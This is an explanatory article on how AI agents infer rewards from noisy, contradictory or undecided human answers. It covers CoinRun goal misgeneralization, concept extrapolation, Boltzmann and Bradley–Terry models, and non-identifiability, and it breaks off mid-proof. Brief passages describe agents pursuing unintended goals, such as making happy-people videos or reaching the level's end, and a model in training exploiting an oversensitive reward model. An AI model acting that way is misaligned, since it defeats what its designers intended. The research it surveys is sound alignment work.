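# How an AI should learn from random, contradictory and undecided human answers about its reward

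## Asking people which reward they meant

In reward learning, an AI system infers its goal from what people show or tell it. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts to maximize a number called reward, and a reward function determines how much reward each situation brings. A programmer can write that function for a board game, but nobody knows how to write one for "make people happy", so engineers collect examples, demonstrations or comparisons and let the agent find a function that fits them.

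Usually more than one reward function fits the data, because the data come from a limited range of situations. Two functions can fit all of those situations equally well and still imply different actions in a new one. The agent can ask a person which function they meant, which works well if the person knows the answer and gives it correctly. But people sometimes answer at random, contradict themselves, say they can't decide, or go on disagreeing with each other, and it is not obvious what the agent should conclude from this.

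### Two rewards, one set of data

The standard small example is CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and picks up a single coin at the far right. Only the coin brings reward, but "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fit every level equally well.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents still ran and jumped well, but they mostly went straight past the coin to the end of the level. In another experiment, the same researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then placed it in a maze containing a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on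 whether the designers cared about shape or colour, which can't be determined from the training data.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training, which maximises average reward, can leave the wrong goal in place if the situations that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough. The paper's alternative, which minimises the agent's worst expected shortfall from the best achievable reward, is provably robust under idealised training, though current versions still sometimes produce the wrong goal. All of these remedies need levels in which the coin is not at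 the right-hand end, and somebody has to supply the correct reward for those levels.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then at the company Aligned AI, gives a second example, with higher stakes. An agent learns from videos of happy people, which carry high reward, and videos of sad people, which carry low reward. Its designers want it to make people happy, but "make videos of happy people" also fits the data, and a powerful agent with that goal might fill the universe with footage. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he concedes that the video-making goal explains the data best, because it fits perfectly. He hopes the intended goal ranks close behind it, since the videos are much easier to match to real human happiness than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says he believes this strongly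 but has not proved it.

Armstrong calls the general problem model splintering. Features that always occurred together stop doing so, and a concept built on them no longer applies cleanly. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as its example. Before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped, which was easy to check and coincided with the other features of being dead. Then surgeons learned to stop hearts and restart them. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Reward splintering is model splintering that affects a concept a reward depends on. Concept extrapolation repairs the concept by extending it to the new circumstances while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Each way of doing so is an extrapolation, and each candidate reward function that fits everything the agent has been told so far is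 a reward hypothesis.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines this ambiguity exactly. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both make the same policies (rules for choosing actions) optimal under every training distribution. Suppose the second objective leads to very bad results outside those distributions, as judged by the first. The paper proves that if the training method is indifferent between agents that act optimally in training, it may produce one that pursues the second objective. The proof shows only that this can happen, and real training methods are biased towards some objectives. In CoinRun, the bias happened to be towards reaching the right-hand wall. But more data from the same distributions would still not distinguish the two objectives.

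The problem also arises outside games. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models, which are networks that learn from people's preferences to score a language model's outputs. All 25 had similar accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data.

### Generate the candidates, then choose

Armstrong divides the repair into two stages. The agent generates the possible extrapolations, then chooses among them. He calls these stages "diversify" and "disambiguate", after *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022). Its running example is an image classifier that has only seen cows on grass and camels on sand, so it could be sorting by animal or by background. The paper's method trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head must label the training pictures correctly, and a penalty pushes the heads' predictions on new, unlabelled pictures towards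 statistical independence. Ideally, one head learns to sort by animal and another by background. The method then gets labels for the pictures where the heads disagree most, and the label of a single cow in a desert is enough to pick the right head.

In some of their experiments, one label was enough. On harder tasks, where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly throughout training, their method did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two rival methods did with 128.

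The agent needs the unlabelled pictures to work out which question to ask. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of a set of images that each show one handwritten zero above another, or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would also distinguish the classes, so there are hundreds of possible extrapolations. "Top or bottom?" becomes the question worth asking only when the agent meets an unlabelled picture of a zero above a one.

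*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applies the two stages to the game of the same name. The agent trained with the coin at the right, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and no reward information. A proprietary algorithm used this experience to produce two reward functions, one for reaching the right and one for getting the coin. The agent could then show a person two images, each scoring highly under one of the functions, and the person's choice supplied what the paper calls a "single bit of information". After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.13% for an ordinary agent, 55.50% for a crude policy of always heading right, and 65.42% for an agent that maximised the average of the two rewards without asking anyone.

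The answer therefore improved the result by about six percentage points over not asking. More than a quarter of the coins still went uncollected, whether through clumsy play or flaws in the generated reward, and the person's answer could fix neither. The question was also about as easy as one could ask a person, since there were only two candidates and no doubt about which was intended.

### What one answer is worth

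Bayes' rule makes the choosing stage precise. Take the happy-video case and call the two reward hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$. Under $H_1$, people's happiness earns reward. Under $H_2$, recordings of it do. The agent puts a query to a person, meaning a question about which of two outcomes is better:

- Outcome A: happy people, and no recordings.
- Outcome B: recordings of happy people, and no people.

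If $H_1$ is correct then A is better, and if $H_2$ is correct then B is. Before asking, the agent assigns each hypothesis a probability, its prior $P(H)$. It also needs a response model, which is an assumption about how likely each answer $a$ to a query $q$ would be if a given hypothesis were true, written $P(a \mid q, H)$. The probability of the hypothesis after the answer is its posterior:

$$P(H \mid a, q) = \frac{P(a \mid q, H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(a \mid q, H')\,P(H')}$$

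The AI multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the person's answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the agent starts out favouring the recordings, as Armstrong's concession suggests it might, with $P(H_1) = 0.2$ and $P(H_2) = 0.8$. (The numbers are only for illustration.) Suppose also that the person is infallible and always names the better outcome. Then the answer A has probability 1 under $H_1$ and 0 under $H_2$, and

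$$P(H_1 \mid A) = \frac{1 \times 0.2}{1 \times 0.2 + 0 \times 0.8} = 1.$$

One answer settles which reward the person meant, whatever the prior, as long as $H_1$ started with nonzero probability. If the agent never generated $H_1$, no answer can select it, so the result depends heavily on the first stage.

Now keep the answer and change the response model. If the agent assumes that people name the better outcome nine times in ten, the same A raises $H_1$ from 0.2 to about 0.69. The person said exactly the same thing. (The usual choice in practice is the Boltzmann model, in which the odds of picking the better option grow exponentially with the difference in reward.)

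How much the agent learns also depends on what it asks. If it had asked about happy people on film versus an empty world, both hypotheses would predict the same reply and the posterior would equal the prior. Agents therefore look for queries with high expected information, which is how much they expect the answer to reduce their uncertainty about the reward. With the prior above, that uncertainty is 0.72 bits, and an infallible answer to "A or B?" removes all of it.

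*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) shows how this works in robotics, where the input is less tidy. In its example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The cup stays upright, but its distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. The person may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have given all their attention to keeping the cup level. Both explanations make the demonstrations equally likely, so the robot has to ask. The system requests new demonstrations and names the feature the person may have neglected.

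In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replaced the new demonstrations with queries about pairs of movements, chosen by how much information they were expected to provide. They also discarded what the robot had wrongly inferred about the neglected features and restarted it from a flat prior on those features. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about also improved the reward it learned. The experimenters had told participants beforehand what the robot should care about, so they could score the learned reward against a known one. Even so, one participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature relative to the others.

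### When the answers are not infallible

The infallible response model fails when people make mistakes, can't decide or disagree. One mistaken B sets $P(H_1)$ to zero, and multiplying by later likelihoods keeps it there. If the person then corrects themselves and says A, the only remaining hypothesis gives that answer zero probability, so the formula divides zero by zero. "I can't decide" causes the same error immediately. Opposite answers from two people also cause it if the agent treats them as one source. The agent needs a different response model, and the right one depends on what the mistaken, undecided or conflicting answer means.

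Some answers are random because the person misread the question or clicked the wrong image. An agent that treats these mistakes as real answers may pursue recordings because of one wrong click, while an agent that is too quick to assume mistakes will ignore people who mean what they say. Systematic errors are worse. Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. They prove that if the engineer makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in training reproduces the engineer's judgements, including the mistakes.

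Other answers contradict each other. The same person picks A on Monday and B on Friday, or switches when the wording changes. Averaging these answers could leave the agent confident in a reward that the person endorses only when the choice is described one way.

People who find the options about equal may decline to pick one. Forcing them to choose gives the agent a preference they don't have, and agents can exploit such false preferences. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that reward models are oversensitive to differences between equally good responses, and that a model in training can learn to take advantage of this oversensitivity.

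Finally, people may go on disagreeing however carefully each one answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled answers cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. That seems a little too strong, since a lopsided vote should at least produce a larger gap in scores than an even one. But pooled answers can look identical whether people are evenly split or all find the options equal, and an agent that confuses the two may override half the population on a matter they care about.

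All of this assumes that there is a right answer for the agent to find, which Armstrong does not assume. In the AXRP interview, he points out that some concepts extend to new cases in one obvious way, as when a car in a new colour is still a car. Temperature can be extended in at least two ways, as the physicist's derivative of energy with respect to entropy or as the feeling of hot and cold. Elsewhere he has explained that he concentrates on generating extrapolations partly because this has to happen before choosing between them, and partly because there may be no unambiguous choice, as with "liberty".

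The order of the questions might even decide the result. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* describes someone who knows only small black dogs, then meets wolves and Saint Bernards. They stretch "dog" to cover both and later end up with a category of dog-wolves. They would have ended up with a category of dogs if they had met every kind of animal at once.

Someone asked to choose between two extrapolations of "liberty" might hesitate, give a different answer next week, or never agree with their neighbour. They may have no definite view, or they may have one and be bad at reporting it. The agent can't tell which from the answers alone.

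## The view that wrong answers are random slips

The simplest assumption is that the person has a definite reward in mind and sometimes fails to report it. A wrong answer is then like a bad reading from a kitchen scale: the flour has a definite weight, and you can still find it by taking enough readings. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) trace models of this kind to studies of how people tell physical stimuli apart and how city travellers choose their transport.

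There are good reasons to assume that wrong answers are random slips. People who know what they want still slip, and they slip more often when the options are hard to tell apart. An agent that expects slips gives every answer some probability under every hypothesis about the reward, which avoids the failures of the infallible response model. If the slips are independent, the agent can also overcome them by asking again.

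### The Boltzmann model

The usual mathematical version is the Boltzmann model, named after a formula in statistical mechanics. A person with reward function $r$ faces a set $C$ of options and chooses option $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

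$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, with a "playing strength" for each competitor, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

Only the difference in reward matters, so adding ten to both rewards changes nothing. The odds that a person chooses A over B are $e^{\beta(r(A)-r(B))}$, so each extra unit of difference multiplies the odds by the same amount. In this model, people therefore make most of their mistakes when the two rewards are close. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, thinks this property probably explains why the model works as well as it does, but grants that the model misses some of the nuances of human decisions.

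### Where the formula comes from

In one derivation, the person perceives $r(A) + \varepsilon_A/\beta$ instead of $r(A)$, where $\varepsilon_A$ is random noise drawn anew each time. They perceive $r(B)$ with noise in the same way and pick whichever option looks better at that moment, so they can answer the same question differently on two occasions without having changed their mind.

Suppose also that the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities, such as a year's highest flood. The chance that a disturbance falls below $x$ is $e^{-e^{-x}}$. Write $d = \beta(r(A) - r(B))$. The person picks A whenever $\varepsilon_B < \varepsilon_A + d$. To find how often that happens, fix $\varepsilon_A$ at $x$, take the chance that $\varepsilon_B$ falls below $x + d$, and average over $x$:

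$$P(A) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x} e^{-e^{-x}}\, e^{-e^{-(x+d)}}\,dx = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-t(1+e^{-d})}\,dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

where $t = e^{-x}$. That is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the noise is Gaussian instead, the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes. The two curves are nearly the same shape, except that Gaussian noise makes a blatant mistake much rarer.

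The classic argument for Gumbel noise uses the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom that Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on the other options available. Pitis (2026) gives a short proof in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. Let the odds of one option over another be some increasing function $\psi$ of the difference in reward, and let $d_1$ be the difference between A and B and $d_2$ the difference between B and C. The odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, so $\psi(d_1 + d_2) = \psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)$. Only exponential functions satisfy this equation, and an exponential $\psi$ gives the Boltzmann model. Pitis also cites John Yellott's 1977 result that, with at least three options and additive, independent and identically distributed noise, the axiom holds only if the noise is Gumbel.

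When an agent asks "A or B?", there is no third option to change the odds, and Pitis points out that any increasing function of the reward difference satisfies the axiom. With three or more options, the axiom does restrict the choice probabilities, but it is also less believable. Pitis imagines eleven equally good replies from a language model, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann model gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%, only because there are ten of them.

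A second derivation avoids noise altogether. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for options that are good enough. Suppose the agent knows only that the person's choices fall short of the best option by $\varepsilon$ on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The maximum-entropy principle recommends the one that spreads probability as evenly as the constraint allows, so that the agent assumes nothing it doesn't know. The problem is to maximise

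$$-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_c p(c)\,r(c) = \max_c r(c) - \varepsilon.$$

Attaching a multiplier $\beta$ to the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives $\log p(c) = \beta r(c) + \text{constant}$, which is the Boltzmann model again. A larger average shortfall means a smaller $\beta$.

Maximising entropy also adds nothing for a two-option query, because the average shortfall already determines how often the person picks the better option. A constant shortfall does not imply a constant $\beta$ either. A shortfall of 0.1 implies a $\beta$ of about 2.2 when the options differ by 1, but about 1.5 when they differ by 2. The Boltzmann model's substantive claim, that one $\beta$ holds across many questions, is a claim about people that no derivation can establish. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists studies that used the model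 to explain how people bet, where they look in advertisements, and decisions in the brain, which is some evidence for the model's general shape.

### What β does

The table gives the chance that a person picks the better of two options, for several values of $\beta$ and several gaps in reward.

| β | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 62% | 82% |
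| 2 | 55% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| limit as β → ∞ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When $\beta$ is zero, the person answers at random, and their answers carry no information. Assuming this can be useful for part of an answer. Merker and colleagues, who study robots that ask about neglected features, give each feature of a movement its own $\beta$ and set it to zero for features they expect the person to ignore when answering.

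At moderate values of $\beta$, the person answers easy questions more reliably than hard ones. One interpretation, which the 2018 paper takes from Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, is that $\beta$ measures how much effort the person puts into answering. The person starts with no preference and has limited energy to work out which option is better. Under this interpretation, the same person would have a lower $\beta$ at the end of a long day of labelling.

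As $\beta$ grows without limit, every answer becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must be at least as good as every other. This is the infallible response model, which is brittle. A negative $\beta$ describes someone who tends to pick the worse option.

These numbers are meaningful only relative to a fixed reward scale, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities the same. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about noise that varies between prompts, where choices between two options reveal only the reward gap divided by the amount of noise. An engineer training a reward model can often set $\beta$ to 1, because the learned rewards stretch or shrink to compensate. But the choice of $\beta$ matters when the agent compares hypotheses whose rewards already have a fixed scale, or when some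 answers are more reliable than others.

### One formula for many kinds of evidence

People tell robots what they want in many ways besides answering questions. Jeon and colleagues proposed treating nearly all of them as "reward-rational" choices, in which the person picks from a set of options, possibly unstated, and approximately maximises their reward. To model a choice this way, the robot needs to know the person's other options. It also needs a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into a trajectory, the robot's sequence of situations and actions. The probability that the person chooses option $c$ is then proportional to $e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}$.

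| What the person does | What they could have done | What it suggests about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a comparison | Picked the other trajectory | The chosen trajectory is better |
| Gives a demonstration | Demonstrated any other trajectory | Few trajectories are much better than this one |
| Corrects the robot by pushing its arm | Pushed it differently, or not at all | The trajectory that results from this push is better than the alternatives |
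| Switches the robot off | Left it running | Stopping here is better than carrying on |

In the last row, under the reward-rational reading, a person who presses the off switch prefers the trajectory in which the robot stays where it is to the one in which it finishes what it was doing. The robot can apply that preference to other situations, whereas a robot that took the switch at face value would learn only that it should stop. An untouched carpet beside a paved path is also evidence of a preference, because people who didn't mind walking on the carpet would have left marks.

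Since every kind of feedback now has a likelihood, the robot can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods, provided they are independent given the reward. It can also calculate which kind to ask for next. In grid-world simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were best at the start, and comparisons were better later for refining the robot's estimate of the reward. The robot can also learn from the person's choice to reach for the off switch when they could have given it a gentle push.

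The weak point of this view is the set of options the person is assumed to choose from. The robot knows the set in a comparison, because it supplied both trajectories, but has to guess it in a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. Any reply outside the set, such as "I can't decide", has zero probability.

The approach is still standard in 2026. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, apply it to demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections, then analyse the limit of infinite $\beta$, where each comparison rules out some possible rewards. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer rewards from demonstrations in settings including Atari games, using what they call the "standard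 Boltzmann rationality model". *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) changes the usual account of how people value risky outcomes but keeps the Bradley–Terry formula for turning those values into answers.

Language models are the largest application. Annotators compare two replies to the same prompt, and engineers train a reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. Freedman calls this the dominant model for safety fine-tuning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls for richer models of human choice, but it also describes Boltzmann rationality as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and alignment.

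### Counting the answers

The happy-video case shows what an agent with this response model does with a run of mixed answers. Suppose that A, the happy people, is better than B, the recordings, by 1 under $H_1$ and worse by 1 under $H_2$. Set $\beta = 2$. Then

$$P(A \mid H_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88, \qquad P(A \mid H_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2}} \approx 0.12.$$

Under either hypothesis, the person picks the better option 88% of the time.

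By Bayes' rule, each answer multiplies the odds of $H_1$ against $H_2$ by the ratio of that answer's probabilities under the two hypotheses. For the answer A this ratio is $e^2$, or about 7.4, and a B divides the odds by the same number. If the agent starts with a probability of 0.2 for $H_1$, or odds of 1 to 4, one A raises the probability to 0.65 and a second raises it to 0.93.

After $n_A$ answers of A and $n_B$ answers of B,

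$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{answers})}{P(H_2 \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times e^{2(n_A - n_B)}.$$

Suppose the agent asks ten times and gets seven A's and three B's. The factor is $e^8$, so an agent that began with even odds now favours $H_1$ by about 2,981 to 1. The agent that began with odds of 1 to 4 on $H_1$ now favours it by about 745 to 1. If the ten answers split five and five, the factor is 1 and the agent is back at its prior.

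Only the difference between the number of A's and the number of B's affects the posterior. Seven A's and three B's have the same effect as four A's and no B's, or as 52 A's and 48 B's. Each A cancels a B, so an agent that has heard five of each has the same posterior as one that has never asked.

If the B's really are slips, this is how the agent should behave, because a slip in one direction ought to cancel a good answer in the other. But a five–five split is a very odd thing to get from someone who picks the better option 88% of the time. It should happen in only about one set of ten answers in 310, whichever hypothesis is true. A human looking at the record would start to wonder whether the person was answering in the way the agent supposed. The agent has no reason to, because it compares $H_1$ only with $H_2$ and both make the split equally improbable. (A third hypothesis, on which A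 and B were about equally good, would gain from every split.)

### Setting β too high or too low

Those 2,981-to-1 odds depend heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the person is less reliable than the agent thinks, with a true $\beta$ of 0.5, and picks the better option only 62% of the time. Seven A's and three B's should then multiply the odds by $e^{0.5 \times 4}$, which is about 7.4. Starting from even odds, the agent should be 88% sure of $H_1$, but it is 99.97% sure.

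The agent will also be wrong far more often than you would expect from that figure. If $H_1$ is true, this person still gives seven or more B's in ten answers about 4% of the time, and the agent then favours the recordings by at least 2,981 to 1.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version. When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. An agent that assumes people are more rational therefore treats a mistake as stronger evidence against the true reward. The paper also reports grid-world simulations in which an agent learned from five pieces of feedback at a time. Assuming a $\beta$ of 1 seriously harmed learning when the simulated person was much noisier than that. Underestimating the person's $\beta$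 did less harm.

A $\beta$ that is too low mainly makes the agent use more answers than it needs. If a person's true $\beta$ is 2, an agent that knows this needs a lead of three A's to get from even odds to 100 to 1, while an agent that assumes 0.5 needs a lead of ten. An agent that assumes zero never gets there, however many answers it receives. If the agent starts from even odds, a positive $\beta$ that is too high or too low doesn't change which of the two hypotheses comes out ahead, since that depends only on which answer is more common. It does change how sure the agent is, and therefore when it stops asking and acts.

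Assuming too low a $\beta$ can also lead the agent to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one of the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, people were very reliable at comparisons ($\beta = 10$) and very poor at demonstrations ($\beta = 0.1$). An agent that assumed a $\beta$ of 1 for both underrated the comparisons, and using the correct values to choose its queries made a large difference to the reward it learned.

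The researchers found a milder version of this contrast in a study of seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and also answered comparisons. The comparisons were close to optimal, which gives some support to treating wrong answers as occasional slips, but the study was small and the experimenters had told participants which reward to aim for. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing a low $\beta$ when it cannot be estimated from data.

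A low guess for $\beta$ protects the agent only temporarily against a repeated mistake. Someone who misread the question at the start, and thinks B is the outcome with the happy people in it, will keep answering B. The agent counts each answer as new evidence, so with any $\beta$ above zero, enough of these answers will make the agent nearly certain that the person wants recordings.

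## The view that human error follows patterns

People can give the same wrong answer repeatedly because they misread the question, give too much weight to the near future, notice only the most vivid feature of an outcome, or stick with what they did yesterday. If they have to choose while undecided, they may just pick the option on the left. The Boltzmann model treats these errors as random and independent. If they follow a pattern, repeating the question will produce more of the same errors.

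Suppose that people really do want happy people and not recordings, so $H_1$ is true, but the picture of the recordings is brighter and gets 60% of the clicks. With $\beta = 2$ and a reward gap of 1, as before, each A adds 2 to the logarithm of the odds of $H_1$ against $H_2$, and each B subtracts 2. The average answer therefore changes it by

$$0.4 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 2 = -0.4.$$

The agent typically favours the recordings by about 55 to 1 after ten answers and by about 485 million to 1 after fifty.

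This is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the agent's response model and how people actually answer. As answers accumulate, a Bayesian learner settles on whichever of its hypotheses predicts them best, even if nobody wants what that hypothesis rewards. If this agent had also considered a reward for bright pictures, it might well have settled on that.

### Duplicated options

One kind of misspecification comes from the Boltzmann formula's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which also caused the trouble with paraphrased replies. In the standard counterexample from economics, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and then the bus company paints half of its buses blue. The model keeps the odds of driving against taking a red bus at one to one and treats the two colours as equally good, so it predicts that only a third of commuters will now drive. Commuters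 who don't care about colour will instead split 50–25–25 between driving, red buses and blue buses. An agent that fits the model to those figures, with $\beta = 1$, will conclude that the reward for driving is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than for taking either bus, though it would have rated driving and the bus equal before the repainting.

A duplicate option can reverse the agent's conclusion. Suppose someone who ignores file formats chooses between the happy people and the same recordings in two formats. With $\beta = 2$, the model gives the happy people a probability of $e^2/(e^2+2) \approx 0.79$ under $H_1$ and $1/(1+2e^2) \approx 0.06$ under $H_2$. Each choice of the happy people therefore multiplies the odds of $H_1$ by 12.4, and each choice of a recording, in either format, divides them by 4.4. In a two-way choice, both factors would be 7.4. If the person picks the happy people four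 times out of ten, an agent that offered two options favours the recordings by 55 to 1, while an agent that offered three favours the happy people by 3.3 to 1.

Agents can avoid this by asking only questions with two options, but that isn't possible when they learn from demonstrations, because a person who shows a robot one path across a room has passed over thousands of others, many of them nearly identical.

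### Modelling the person more closely

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call for models of people that account for individual differences, context and change over time. A conscientious person may judge a robot differently from a careless one, and a novice who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to evaluate it. Context matters because a doctor may check a medical system's output more carefully than most people check their phone's assistant. People also learn, tire and lose motivation during a session. This is a position paper with 18 research questions and no experiments, and Lindner and El-Assady concede that realistic models would probably make learning harder. An earlier benchmark, B-Pref, simulates systematic mistakes and short-sighted judgements, but they point out that its designers did not base these on human data or on research into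 cognitive biases.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) questions the usual assumption that people comparing two clips of behaviour prefer the one with more total reward, called its partial return. Suppose a delivery van is ten steps from its destination and receives a reward of −1 per step. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either.

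Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the van can still collect from situation $s$. The first clip has a regret of $-10 - (-2 - 8) = 0$, and the second has a regret of $-10 - (-2 - 12) = 4$. Put negative regret into the Boltzmann formula in place of reward, with $\beta = 1$, and it predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

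The choice of model also affects what an agent can learn. Suppose we add 2 to the reward for every step, so that each step earns +1. The partial returns of two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so the predicted answers don't change. But the van's best strategy is now to keep driving and never arrive. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret always determine the best behaviour, but unlimited answers based on partial return may not.

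To test whether real people judge by regret, the researchers taught online workers a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them, after excluding anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred driving into a sheep. The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses mean that the typical probability given to the observed answer was roughly 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model explained the answers very well. The regret model also learned near-optimal driving more often from small sets of answers, though both models learned it from large sets.

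Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, dropped the assumption that errors are independent. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes, of which B is the shortest, but takes route A four days running. If the rewards of the routes are known, the Boltzmann model still predicts B on the fifth day, because it treats every day as a fresh choice. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to whole policies instead:

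$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect to earn. The person gets a policy once and sticks to it, so what they did on Monday is evidence about what they will do on Friday.

This matters a great deal to an agent that repeats its questions. In the extreme case, a person settles on an answer once, with an 88% chance of choosing the better one, and repeats it whenever the agent asks. Ten B's from this person provide only as much evidence as one, and should multiply the odds of the recordings by 7.4. An agent that treated them as ten independent answers would multiply the odds by 485 million.

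Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's next actions no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a network trained on other people's games, and adapted to each player within a single game of under three minutes. Laidlaw and Dragan knew the reward in these tests and left reward learning to future work. They argue that if a model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the reward from behaviour either. That seems too strong, since an agent with the wrong $\beta$ predicts people badly but can still rank two hypotheses correctly.

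### One behaviour, many rewards

A better model of the person helps only if the agent can tell that it is better. Stuart Armstrong and the machine-learning researcher Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that the agent can't tell this from behaviour alone.

They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a procedure that turns any reward into a policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. A rational planner turns $R$ into the best policy for $R$, and a biased planner turns it into a different policy. At best, the agent can learn the person's entire policy $\pi$. A planner and a reward explain the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

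Every possible reward $R$ passes that test, because the planner $p$ can ignore its input and always return $\pi$. Someone who always picks the recordings may want recordings and choose well, want happy people and choose as badly as they can, or want nothing and answer by reflex.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and consider three silly explanations of a person's behaviour:

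| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and returns $\pi$ |
| Perfection | 1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Perversity | −1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

A program that already contains $\pi$ needs only a few more lines to produce any of these pairs, so

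$$K(\text{silly pair}) \le K(\pi) + c_1.$$

And any pair that explains the behaviour, including the true one, yields $\pi$ when you run its planner on its reward, so

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c_2.$$

Putting the two together gives

$$K(\text{silly pair}) \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2.$$

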